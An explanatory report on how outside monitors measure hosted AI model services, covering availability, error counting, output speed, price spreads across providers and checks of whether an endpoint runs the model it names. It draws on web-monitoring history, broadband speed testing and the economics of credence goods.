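# Continuous Third-Party Monitoring of Hosted AI Services: Uptime, Speed, Price and Model Identity

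## What buyers of a hosted AI service cannot see

A hosted AI service is an AI model that a company, called the provider, runs on its own computers and sells to others over the internet. The provider may or may not have trained the model. Customers reach the model through an endpoint, which is one provider's address for one model. They send text to that address, and the provider sends text back and charges them for it. All the processing happens on machines that customers cannot access.

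A monitor is an outside party that repeatedly measures hosted AI services and publishes or sells the results. The best known, Artificial Analysis, covers more than 100 providers and 1,000 endpoints. Much of the work is similar to what older monitors did for websites, broadband lines and shop prices, such as checking whether a service responds, how fast it is and what it charges. Checking whether a service runs the model it advertises is less familiar.

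### The path of one request

Suppose a company wants a model to summarise a customer's complaint. Its program sends the complaint to an endpoint, along with the name of a model and a few settings, such as a cap on the length of the reply. The provider's software splits the text into tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words, which are also the unit of billing), batches the request with other customers' requests, and sends the batch to a machine that holds the model. The model writes its reply one token at a time. The time to first token is the number of seconds between sending the request and receiving the first token. Output speed is the number of tokens that arrive per second, though monitors differ in which seconds they count.

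A provider can change almost any part of a hosted AI service without telling the customer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests endpoints every few hours for shifts in behaviour. It lists new weights, a new tokenizer, different serving software, caching, routing and hardware as possible causes. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at a provider called Parasail, whose team confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved to another hardware supplier. This ordinary maintenance altered the replies enough for an outside test to detect the change.

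A hosted model's output can change without anyone deciding to change it. Providers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the provider is, and with much of today's serving software it slightly alters the arithmetic. The same request can therefore produce different text at noon and at midnight, even when the customer has set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero.

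Providers can also save money through quantization, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision. This makes the model cheaper and faster to run but sometimes less accurate. Another way to save money is to limit how much the model may write. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared endpoints for GLM-5.2 with a reference deployment, a copy of the model run by the monitor itself. Tight output limits cut some replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference's result or less on a set of hard science questions. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested settings. Artificial Analysis attributes these gaps to providers trading accuracy for speed and cost, and sometimes to bugs.

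The largest change a seller can make is to replace the model with a newer version or a smaller model from the same family. The reply normally includes a model name, but the seller supplies it.

### Why twenty companies sell the same model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the creator has published. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and its licence allows commercial use with restrictions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*. Any company with enough suitable chips can therefore sell access to it in competition with Z.ai. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 28 endpoints from 24 providers, since some companies sell both a standard and a fast version. Prices ranged from $0.12 to $2.52 per million tokens, a 21-fold spread for nominally the same product.

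Providers differ in more than price. These are five of the fifteen providers in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, as of autumn 2026. A "task" is an average item from the monitor's own test suite, and accuracy is a percentage of the reference deployment's score.

| Provider | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Accuracy | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
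| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 11.0 | 100% | 11.9% |
| DeepInfra | $0.09 | 86.0 | 98% | 31.6% |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | 4.9 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | $0.21 | 6.3 | 78% | 0.0% |
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 0.9 | 92% | 0.7% |

Buyers could not rely on a high price as a sign of a faithful copy here. CoreWeave was the cheapest of the fifteen and matched the reference, while Google Vertex cost almost three times as much and fell well short of it. Price was even more misleading for GLM-5.3, where the most expensive endpoint, at $34.52 per task, reached 67% of the reference and the cheapest, at $0.45, reached 96%.

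Many customers let a router choose their provider. A router is a service that forwards each request to one of several providers. One example is OpenRouter, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes as a major marketplace for AI models. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, by default it sets aside providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds, then picks among the cheapest of the rest, with each provider's probability inversely proportional to the square of its price. If it is picking among three providers that charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, about 73% of requests go first to the cheapest, 18% to the second and 8% to the third. If the chosen provider fails, the router tries another.

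OpenRouter can send two identical requests, made a second apart, to different companies' machines. By default, it may send a request to a provider that doesn't support one of the customer's settings, and that provider will ignore the setting. Customers can set the order of providers, exclude some, or accept only certain levels of quantization. OpenRouter acknowledges that some providers serve more heavily quantized versions that perform worse than the same model elsewhere, and it has no quality score for customers to sort by. When a request lets the model use outside tools, OpenRouter ranks providers on tool-call quality first. For other requests, the default rule favors low prices and uptime. A provider that cuts precision to lower its price will therefore attract more traffic, and the rule has no penalty for lower quality.

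### Price, speed and faithfulness as kinds of goods

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) distinguishes search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, which show only in use, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced credence qualities, which a buyer may not be able to judge even after use. Whether tuna was caught without harming dolphins is one such quality, since a buyer can't tell by eating it.

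Price is a search quality, meaning one that buyers can look up before they commit, because providers post it. However, the bill also depends on how many tokens the model writes, which a customer learns only by using it. Speed and availability (the share of time or of requests in which a service works) are experience qualities. Nelson thought that a buyer's main control over experience qualities was the choice of whether to buy again. That works fairly well for tuna, because one can is much like the next, but an endpoint's speed varies with load and with the provider's latest changes, so last week's experience is a weaker guide. A monitor with weeks of measurements can turn speed and availability into something close to search qualities.

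Whether a service runs the model it names is mostly a credence quality, meaning one that buyers can't easily verify even after use. Models word their answers differently from one attempt to the next, so one odd reply proves very little. Leshin and colleagues send an endpoint 800 short requests to take a single "fingerprint" of it. A customer could do the same, or rent machines and run a copy of the model for comparison, but few would find it worth the money for their own use. A monitor can pay for the check once on behalf of thousands of buyers.

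*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sorts the well-known problems in markets for credence goods into undertreatment (the seller does too little), overtreatment (the seller does too much) and overcharging (the seller bills for something better than the buyer got). A provider that sells a heavily quantized model at the full-precision price is overcharging if the answers are still good enough, and undertreating if they aren't. The paper opens with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk of your car, but the buyer of a hosted model has no similar physical evidence to ask for.

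Publishing the facts may not fix the market. In an experiment reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), 936 people played buyers and sellers under sixteen sets of rules. Liability, which required sellers to deliver a quality sufficient for the buyer's need, made a large difference to how well the market worked. Verifiability, which let sellers charge only for the quality they delivered, made little difference, as did letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Competition lowered prices but made the market more efficient only when liability was in force. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) presents a theoretical model of a competitive market in which no equilibrium is free of fraud.

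The experiment applies only loosely to hosted AI services. Its buyers were like car owners, who don't know what repair they need but can tell whether the car runs afterwards. Someone who orders GLM-5.3 knows which model they want but can't tell whether they got it, which is closer to the dolphin case. The buyers in the experiment could also remember only their own dealings with a seller, while anyone can read a monitor's record. A public record ought to matter more where buyers learn little from their own purchases. The warning about liability still seems right, though, because a monitor can't make a provider liable.

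### What a monitor adds to accountability

People often say that monitors "hold providers accountable". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability narrowly enough to test this claim. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone isn't enough for Bovens, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it.

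By itself, a monitor supplies information and a kind of judgement, since a ranking shows which providers did badly. In Bovens's account the actor reports on itself, whereas a monitor gets its information without the provider's help, so the provider can't leave out a bad week. But the monitor's measurements can show that accuracy fell on Tuesday without showing why. The monitor can ask the provider for an explanation, and Parasail gave one, but it has no power to require an answer.

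A monitor has to rely on others to impose formal consequences. Bovens allows for this in his account of accountability, where ombudsmen and audit offices expose waste that they have no power to stop, and parliaments then apply the pressure. For a hosted AI service, the pressure could come from customers who leave, a router that sends traffic elsewhere, a regulator, or a service-level agreement, the contract term that promises a level of service and a remedy if the provider misses it. Bovens also counts bad publicity as an informal consequence, and it is the only sanction a monitor can apply alone. He mentions school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands who put their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Providers may react to a ranking in the same way, even before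 any customers leave.

Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", where outsiders can't tell which of several parties caused a failure. A slow or strange reply may be the fault of the router, the provider, the provider's hardware supplier or the model's creator, and these faults can look identical from outside.

### Monitoring, benchmarking and auditing

Continuous monitoring has several close relatives. A one-off benchmark measures the same things once. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics exam 32 times against gpt-oss-120b at each of several providers, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, remarked on how much the scores differed. How long such a result stays true depends on the endpoint. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues watched several providers of the model Kimi K2. The endpoint of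 its creator, Moonshot, stayed stable all month, while DeepInfra's registered a change at nearly every check. A single benchmark would have described the first well and told a buyer very little about the second. (Leshin and colleagues do caution that constant random variation in a provider's machinery can be hard to tell from real changes.)

Thorough tests are too expensive to repeat every few hours, so monitors tend to run light tests often and heavy ones rarely. One company may do both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines an endpoint's error rate over the past five days, while the company's accuracy scores are dated and refreshed periodically. Of the two, only the error rate is monitoring in the full sense, since the accuracy scores are closer to a repeated benchmark.

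A status page is the provider's report on its own service. The provider knows the causes of a failure, which no outsider does, but it also decides what counts as an incident. A customer's private logs record the customer's actual work rather than test questions, but they can't show whether a competitor would have done better, and other buyers never see them.

In a formal audit, an auditor with access to the provider's machines and records could check which weights are loaded and judge the findings against criteria fixed in advance by law or contract. This would be far stronger evidence of model identity than any number of outside questions. But an audit normally requires the provider's consent or a legal power, and it covers only the period the auditor examined. A monitor can run all year and needs no more permission than any customer does, but it can test the service only through its endpoint.

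Monitoring has five steps. First, the monitor sends scheduled test requests, called probes, from a vantage point (a particular place and network). If the provider recognises a probe, it can serve it better than ordinary customers' requests. Second, the monitor records the times, errors, prices and text from the replies. Third, it compares this record with last month's record for the same endpoint, with rival endpoints or with a reference deployment. Fourth, it publishes the results. Fifth, someone responds to them. The provider may fix the fault or dispute the result, a customer may switch providers, or a regulator may open a case.

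## Measuring whether a service is up

Sending scheduled requests to check whether a service responds is almost as old as the commercial web. Keynote Systems, a Californian company founded in 1995, sold this as a service to businesses that depended on their websites. Keynote's *A Position Paper for the 5 November 1998 W3C Workshop* (1998) describes more than 60 workstations placed inside the networks of internet providers such as Sprint and UUNet. Every 15 minutes they downloaded web pages, timed each stage of the download and recorded any errors. Clients could look up the results in a central database in San Mateo, and the system could send an alert when a page failed. Most of the data was available only to the client, but Keynote gave some away, and the magazine *Boardwatch* used Keynote's measurements to rank internet backbones.

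Ten years later Keynote had measuring machines in more than 50 cities, according to an ITPro interview with its chief executive, *Keynote's Umang Gupta on the health of the Net* (2008). By then customers wanted to know whether a visitor could complete a purchase or a bank enquiry, since a homepage can load while the checkout is broken. Other companies made the basic check cheaper or more public. Netcraft, in Britain, published monthly rankings of web hosts by their share of failed requests, and Pingdom, in Sweden, sold checks as frequent as once a minute to owners of small sites. Downdetector counts the people who report a problem with a service, rather than probing the service itself, and treats an unusually high count as a sign of an outage.

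Chen and Perkowitz (2002), in *Using End-User Latency to Manage Internet Infrastructure*, sorted these services into robot-based and traffic-based. Keynote's machines were robots, which made the same artificial visit from the same kind of computer each time. In the traffic-based method, a site adds a script to its own pages to time real visits in each visitor's browser. Robots make results easy to compare but miss the variety of real users. Chen and Perkowitz worked for Appliant, which sold the traffic-based kind. Their method can miss outages because the script can't run if the page never loads.

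Google's engineers later found problems with both probes and counts of real requests. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Meaningful Availability* that years of effort had not produced probes that represented real work on Google's office software. In one Gmail outage only attachments failed, so a probe that opened plain messages would have missed it. Google's most active users dominated the request counts because they made about 1,000 times as many requests as the least active. Counts also understate an outage when people give up, and overstate it when software retries automatically. The engineers instead calculated up and down minutes separately for each user, which requires logs that no outside monitor has.

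### How much a schedule of probes can catch

Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, 99% availability allows 7.2 hours of failure, 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes, and 99.99% allows 4.3 minutes. These percentages don't show how the failures are spread over time. Hauer and colleagues compare a service that fails for ten seconds every hour with one that fails for six hours once a quarter. Over 90 days, each is down for six hours in total, which is 99.7% availability, but automatic retries hide most of the ten-second failures from users and can't hide the six-hour outage.

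If an outage is shorter than the interval between probes and starts at a random moment, the chance of catching it is its length divided by the interval. Keynote's 15-minute schedule would catch a ten-minute outage two times in three. A six-hour schedule would catch it about 3% of the time. For recent examples, the status page of Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, recorded three short incidents in November 2026:

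| Incident | Length | Chance of detection, every 15 minutes | Chance of detection, every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November, overload errors on two models | 4 minutes | 27% | 1% |
| 8 November, elevated errors | 14 minutes | 93% | 4% |
| 16 November, several services | 73 minutes | 100% | 20% |

Checking every six hours would miss all three outages about 75% of the time, assuming each outage breaks every request. Partial outages are even harder to detect.

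Missed outages don't bias the long-run average. A probe that runs every six hours misses, on average, 35 ten-minute outages for each one it catches, but the one it catches counts as six hours of downtime. These errors cancel over years, but the published figure for a single week with such an outage will be either slightly too high or much too low.

The precision of an uptime estimate depends on the number of probes, *n*. If a share *p* of them fail, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). This approximation is poor when failures are rare. If no probes fail, a better guide is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Probing every 15 minutes for 30 days gives 2,880 probes. If all succeed, they support a claim of at least about 99.9% availability. If three fail, measured availability is 99.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.70%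 to 99.98%. Supporting a claim of 99.99% takes about 30,000 probes without a failure, or ten months at the same rate.

The calculation treats probes as independent, but one outage can make several consecutive probes fail. A 45-minute outage, for example, breaks three probes spaced 15 minutes apart. The formula therefore overstates the uncertainty about uptime in the past month, because regular probes measure the length of a complete outage to within 15 minutes. But it understates the uncertainty about the coming month, because a single outage is weak evidence of how often outages happen, even if it broke many probes.

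### When an AI request has failed

A web server usually either delivers a page or doesn't, but a model's reply can take minutes, stop halfway, or arrive intact and contain a refusal. Monitors start from the status code, a three-digit number sent with every web response. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean the customer's request was at fault, and those in the 500s mean the server was at fault. Code 429, a rate limit, means the customer has sent too many requests or the provider is too busy.

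Providers don't use HTTP status codes consistently. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models through AI Ping, a measuring and routing service that employs several of the researchers. Some failed requests returned code 200, which means success, with an empty reply or an error message instead of an answer. Others failed because of a fault in the provider's own server but returned code 400, which means the customer's request was faulty. A monitor that checks only the codes would count the first kind as successes and might not count the second against the provider.

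A monitor can also cause the failures it records. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of errors in web services that AI agents use as tools, found a vendor that signalled rate limiting with a bare HTTP 400, the code for a bad request. To avoid blaming the vendor for errors caused by the study's own traffic, the researchers spaced requests four seconds apart and repeated every request that returned a code in the 400s, because a rate limit usually clears while a bad request fails every time.

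The number of timeouts a monitor records depends on how long it waits for a response. With a longer deadline, some requests that would have counted as failures count as slow successes. Li and colleagues found slow-response rates below 0.3% at some providers that handled more than a million calls, and close to 5% at others with less traffic. They had not published their threshold for "slow", so nobody else can reproduce those rates.

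Artificial Analysis introduced its endpoint error rate on 3 November 2026, in version 3.0.0 of Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It is the share of requests over the past five days that failed on the endpoint's side. The same version cut testing from every three hours to every six. OpenRouter divides successful requests by total requests after setting aside the errors that it doesn't hold against the provider. The two companies sort failures differently, going by the December 2026 text of OpenRouter's *For providers*:

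| Event | Counts against the provider at Artificial Analysis | Counts against the provider at OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Yes | Yes |
| Timeout | Yes | Yes |
| Rate limit (429) | Yes | No, tracked separately |
| Reply broken off by an error at the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected key or exhausted credit | No | Yes |
| Invalid or over-long request | No | No |
| Safety block | No | No, if the code is 403 |

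Even small changes to the list of errors that affect uptime matter to anyone comparing figures over time. The June 2026 version of OpenRouter's *Provider Integration* did not include code 408 (request timeout) in that list.

The treatment of rate limits affects the result most. Suppose an endpoint receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 succeed, 80 hit a rate limit, 15 meet a server error and 5 trigger a safety block. By Artificial Analysis' rule, 95 of 995 requests failed, an error rate of 9.5%. By OpenRouter's rule, 900 of 915 succeeded, an uptime of 98.4%. OpenRouter advises overloaded providers to return 429s early so that it can send the traffic elsewhere. This works for a router's customers, who get an answer from another provider. A customer with a contract at only one provider is turned away, so Artificial Analysis' stricter count better reflects their experience. Some providers signal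 overload with a 529 instead, which OpenRouter counts against their uptime.

Excluding safety blocks when measuring uptime is reasonable if the provider meant to block the request. But a blocked legitimate question is still a failure for the customer, and OpenRouter's *Reliability & Automatic Failover* lists moderation refusals among the predictable reasons that requests fail, along with outages, rate limits and over-long inputs. Whether or not safety blocks are included, the count misses refusals that the model writes as ordinary replies, because those requests return a success status code.

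Artificial Analysis also tests agentic tasks, in which a model works through many requests in a row. It counts the whole session as one request, which fails if any part of it fails. If each request has a 1% chance of failing, a session of 20 fails 18% of the time. This is a fair measure for people who run agents, since a single error may ruin their task. But subtracting the endpoint error rate from 100% doesn't give availability in Keynote's sense. The method helps explain why DeepInfra's failure rate on gpt-oss-120b was as high as 31.6%, because the tests run under concurrent load and count rate limits and broken sessions as failures.

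A good score also needs careful interpretation. Crusoe had a 0.0% failure rate on the same model, but testing every six hours for five days gives only 20 rounds. If all the requests in a round succeed or fail together, 20 rounds without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Each round contains several requests, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but it is still far too large to distinguish 99.9% availability from 99%. Artificial Analysis also runs its tests from a single Google data-centre region in the central United States, so a network fault between there and the provider can look like a fault at the provider.

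### What routers' logs add

A router handles real requests at all hours, so an outage at a busy endpoint is unlikely to go undetected. Its logs are the closest this market has to traffic-based measurement. Unlike Appliant's script, a router can record requests that got no answer. It also doesn't need the provider's cooperation.

Uptime calculated from a router's own traffic can be too high, because the router sends fewer requests to an endpoint that is failing. OpenRouter lowers an endpoint's priority when its uptime falls below 95%, and uses it only as a fallback below 80%. Suppose an endpoint normally gets 1,000 requests an hour and fails completely for two hours of a day. With steady traffic, its uptime for the day is 91.7%. If the router cuts its traffic to 50 requests an hour during the outage, the log shows 22,000 successes and 100 failures, an uptime of 99.5%. Google's engineers found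 the same bias when users gave up and stopped sending requests, but a router diverts traffic within seconds.

Vercel, which runs a router called AI Gateway, leaves out every status code in the 400s, reasoning that the provider was reachable and responded. *AI Gateway Uptime and Provider Status* defines provider uptime, which counts each attempt at a given provider, and gateway uptime, which counts only the last attempt at each request, after any fallbacks. If two providers each failed 5% of the time, independently, the gateway would fail 0.25% of the time. In practice, providers often share a cloud or a network, so their failures aren't independent and the gain is smaller. Once Vercel has a first measurement for a provider, its status display also shows a green bar for any period without traffic. Vercel describes this bar as a placeholder, but a buyer glancing at the display will read it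 as good service.

Buyers can't use prices as a substitute for measuring availability. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent requests to competing providers of six open-weight models, with fallbacks switched off so that each request reached the intended provider. For a given model and task, more expensive providers were consistently faster, but the median correlation between price and availability was zero. In a repeat 13 days later, the cheapest provider that was both accurate and available had changed in 4 of 17 cases. Prices had mostly stayed the same, and the changes came mainly from endpoints that had recovered, hit rate limits or left the market.

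### Official and outside figures for 2026

Anthropic's status page showed uptime of around 99.05% for its Claude API, the service that developers use, over the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute (2026), which researches data centre reliability, put this at roughly 20 hours of disruption and called it substandard for enterprise use. The 90-day figure Anthropic reported rose to 99.17% on 10 June and to 99.46%, or about 12 hours of failure, on 26 August. The figure for its chat service, claude.ai, rose from 98.82% to 99.36% between those two dates.

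Outside figures for Anthropic and for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are hard to reconcile with these or with each other:

| Measure | Anthropic or Claude | OpenAI or ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hours in February 2026 (IsDown) | 282 | 80 |
| "Uptime" over 90 days (Pulsetic) | 94.61% | 86.59% |
| Days of unusually many user reports, January to March 2026 (Downdetector) | 39 | 2 |

IsDown collects companies' status pages and adds up the incidents. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counted 55 incidents at Anthropic totaling 282 hours, equivalent to 42% of the month. Anthropic's official figure implies about 20 hours of disruption over 90 days that included nearly all of that February. Both figures can be correct, because an incident stays open until somebody closes it, two can run at once, and most of these were elevated error rates on particular models, during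 which many requests still went through. The same report lists no incidents for xAI, the maker of Grok, but a record like this may only mean that a company posts little. IsDown's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* warns that a service may report more incidents because it is more open.

Pulsetic, which sells uptime monitoring, seems to calculate uptime by counting the hours incidents stay open as downtime. Its *Service comparison* ranks Claude first with 94.61%, which would mean 116 hours of downtime in 90 days. Pulsetic's *OpenAI vs. ChatGPT* gives OpenAI 87.26% and a longest outage of 139 hours. An OpenAI outage of nearly six days would have been world news, so a minor incident that stayed open that long is far more likely. Pulsetic's list does include open-ended entries, such as some users having trouble with their accounts. These percentages shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's.

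Several other trackers that look independent repeat the providers' own reports. BrokenAI (2026) scores providers with a weighted formula and states that it runs no probes. LLMStatus' *Is OpenAI Down?* displays "Live probe in progress", but it actually checks OpenAI's status page every two minutes. Such a site can't report an outage before the provider does. Anthropic first posted about the 16 November incident 17 minutes after it began. Its first post about the 8 November incident came after 10 minutes, and that incident ended four minutes later.

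Official uptime percentages can understate an outage because they are averages. OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. If one of ten equally used models fails for a day, the combined figure for that day is 90%, even though that model was unavailable all day. This matters most when a contract ties service credits (partial refunds) to the combined figure.

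User reports are independent of both the provider and the monitor, but they reflect annoyance as well as failure. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* summarises an analysis by Downdetector's owner of US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. The analysis defines a disruption day as one with more than ten times a service's own median number of reports. Four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. Some of these disruptions were real, given what Anthropic's own status page recorded. But a service that gains users quickly will pass ten times its old median even if its reliability doesn't change. ChatGPT starts from a higher base, and had only two disruption days despite some of the largest spikes in raw reports.

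User reports can also make an outage look larger than the provider's label does. On 4 February 2026, Downdetector received more than 12,000 reports about ChatGPT at the peak (Gülen, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT recovers from major afternoon outage*). IsDown's *ChatGPT Availability Impacted* (2026) lists the incident as "minor", with a duration of about three hours. The number of reports depends on how many people use a service, while the label depends on what share of the service broke, so neither is much use for checking the other.

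Users also cannot tell where a fault lies. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had disruptions at about the same time, which the companies confirmed, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* reported that shared internet infrastructure was suspected but that no common cause had been confirmed. Timed probes of all four services from several networks could have narrowed down the cause by showing whether the failures began in the same minute and whether they depended on the route. Tests every six hours from one place would most likely have missed the start.

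## Measuring how fast a service is

A speed figure depends on what the monitor times, where the test runs from and how busy the service is. People who measure home broadband have faced the same choices for nearly twenty years. Some put a device in the home that tests the line on a schedule, while others let users start a test whenever they like.

### Scheduled tests in volunteers' homes

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, launched its Measuring Broadband America programme in 2011. Its contractor SamKnows sent volunteers a measuring device called a Whitebox, which they connected to their router by cable. The device automatically tested the line against servers outside the internet provider's network.

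According to the FCC's *Technical Appendix to the Thirteenth MBA Report*, in autumn 2022 the device ran one download test in each six-hour window from midnight to 6 p.m., then one in each two-hour window until midnight. Half the tests therefore fell between 6 p.m. and midnight, a period that includes the evening peak. *Measuring Broadband America*, a 2023 retrospective by Burger, Krishnaswamy and Schulzrinne, one of whom was an FCC employee, explains that each test ran at a random time within its window.

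Before each test, the device checked the household's traffic for up to 30 seconds. If anyone was sending or receiving more than 200 kilobits per second, less than a video call needs, it waited five seconds and checked again. If the line stayed busy through six retries, it skipped the test. The test downloaded data over eight connections at once. Internet connections start slowly by design and speed up until they reach the line's limit, so the device waited until three chunks in a row had arrived at similar speeds on every connection. It then counted the data that arrived in the next ten seconds.

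Burger and colleagues give a minimum of 45 devices for each speed tier (a plan sold at a particular advertised speed). The thirteenth report required only 30, each with at least five days of valid data. If speeds within a tier have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the 95% margin of error on that average is about 6% with 45 devices and 7% with 30. Either sample is large enough to check whether a provider roughly delivers the speed it advertises, but too small to rank two providers with similar speeds.

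These rules isolate the part of the connection that the internet provider controls. Burger and colleagues defend the idle-line rule because a test on a busy line would measure only the capacity the household had left over, and would slow down the volunteers' own use, so some would quit. But the results then leave out the effects of weak Wi-Fi and a housemate's downloads, and describe the line when nobody in the house is using it, which is not when people care about its speed.

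The rule may also have made providers look slightly better than they were. Devices skip more tests in busy households, and households tend to be busy in the evening, when neighbours sharing a network also slow each other down. The programme could still measure that congestion in idle homes, so the effect is probably small.

Other gaps came from the budget. The programme covered only each provider's most popular plans. Its last report left out gigabit plans because providers doubted that the device could measure them, although an investigation with one provider concluded that it could. Ohio had 9.7% of the devices in that report but 3.5% of US broadband subscribers, while California had 4.9% of the devices and 12.8% of the subscribers.

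The expensive design let the FCC compare measured speeds with advertised ones, which a simple speed test can't do. In a 2010 FCC survey, 80% of broadband customers didn't know what speed they had bought, so SamKnows checked every volunteer's plan against the provider's records. The FCC also published an "80/80 consistent speed", the speed that at least 80% of homes on a plan reached at least 80% of the time at peak hours. A provider with a good average speed but frequent slowdowns at peak hours would do badly on this measure.

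The programme no longer runs. The FCC ended its partnership with SamKnows on 1 August 2023, according to *Measuring Broadband America*, a notice to participants in Hawaii from the state's Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs. RCR Wireless News' *Regular network performance testing will be key to reinforce state broadband programs* attributes this to a funding cut. The FCC's thirteenth report, *Measuring Fixed Broadband* (2024), came out a year later, with measurements from September and October 2022.

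### Tests that users start themselves

Most people who have measured their own connection used a crowdsourced test, such as Ookla's Speedtest or Measurement Lab's. The user opens a website or an app and presses a button. Each test costs little to run, so these services collect far more results than the 2,025 homes behind the FCC's last report, and from far more places. For many plans, the FCC had only one device in a whole state.

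But the sample is self-selected. Many people test their connection only when something seems wrong. Others run a test, move their Wi-Fi router and run it again, which produces several results from one home. *Measuring Internet Speed*, a review in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes two consecutive tests in the same home, in which a phone on Wi-Fi recorded just under half the speed that the router did. The review also cites a 2013 finding that on lines faster than 25 megabits per second, the home's Wi-Fi was almost always the bottleneck. A phone also can't detect traffic from other devices in the home, so any slowdown they cause is attributed to the internet provider.

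Most of these biases make the provider look slower than it is, but the choice of test server can make it look either slower or faster. In one comparison in the review, a test based on Measurement Lab's software mistakenly located a user from Princeton, New Jersey, in Philadelphia, and then connected to a server in New York City, more than 50 miles from Princeton. Ookla's test picked a server 21 miles away, inside the network of the user's provider. Such a short path favours the provider, since most of what people do online involves servers further away. SamKnows therefore uses only servers outside the providers' networks for its regulatory studies.

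The tests also calculated speed differently. At the time of the review, Ookla discarded the slowest samples, which removed most of the warm-up. Measurement Lab's test included the warm-up and ran over a single connection, which often can't use all of a fast line's capacity. The two tests could therefore give very different results for the same line, even if neither had a bug.

Since its own programme ended, the FCC has used crowdsourced data. In August 2026 it cited Ookla figures showing that average download speeds on fixed wireless (home broadband delivered by radio) had risen 25.1% between late 2024 and early 2026. Such an average can rise without anyone's connection improving if a larger share of tests comes from places with faster service. About 70% of fixed wireless tests in the second quarter of 2026 came from urban users, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, which warns that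 test counts aren't a direct measure of subscribers. A shift towards cities can't fully explain the increase, because the rural average rose even more, by 28.7%.

Communications Daily's *ISPs* (2024) reported that Ookla has recommended tests that consumers start from a router, because Wi-Fi makes results from other devices unreliable. That would fix the Wi-Fi problem, but consumers would still decide when to test.

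The logs of AI routers such as OpenRouter avoid most of this self-selection, because customers don't send their requests as tests. But the mix of short questions and long documents in the logs differs between providers. A monitor has to send its own requests to compare providers on the same workload.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates speed

Artificial Analysis uses the scheduled design. Under version 3.0.0 of its method, it tests each endpoint every six hours, or every 18 hours if the model is deprecated. Each run has four workloads. Three use single requests with inputs of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The fourth is a multi-turn agentic task, in which the model uses tools between requests. Every endpoint in a run receives the same prompts and tasks.

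All the workloads run under concurrent load, meaning that the monitor has several requests in progress at once. This is nearly the opposite of the idle-line rule. SamKnows even staggers its devices' tests so that they don't slow the network they are measuring. The difference makes sense because a household can stop using its line for ten seconds, whereas a provider's other customers keep using the service during a test. Companies that build products on these models also send many requests at once. However, the result depends on how much load the monitor adds, and Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the number of simultaneous requests.

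For each request, the monitor divides the number of output tokens by the time from sending the request to receiving the last token. If *N* is the number of tokens, *W* the wait for the first one and *T* the time over which the rest arrive, the output speed is

*N* / (*W* + *T*)

In a multi-turn session, the monitor adds up the tokens and the time the endpoint took to answer, leaving out the time that tools took to run. It then combines the results in three steps:

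1. Within a run, it takes the median speed of each workload's requests. A multi-turn workload has only one session per run, so that session's speed stands alone.
2. For each workload, it averages these medians over the past five days. With a run every six hours, that makes 20 runs.
3. It averages the four workloads, giving each the same weight, to get the endpoint's headline speed.

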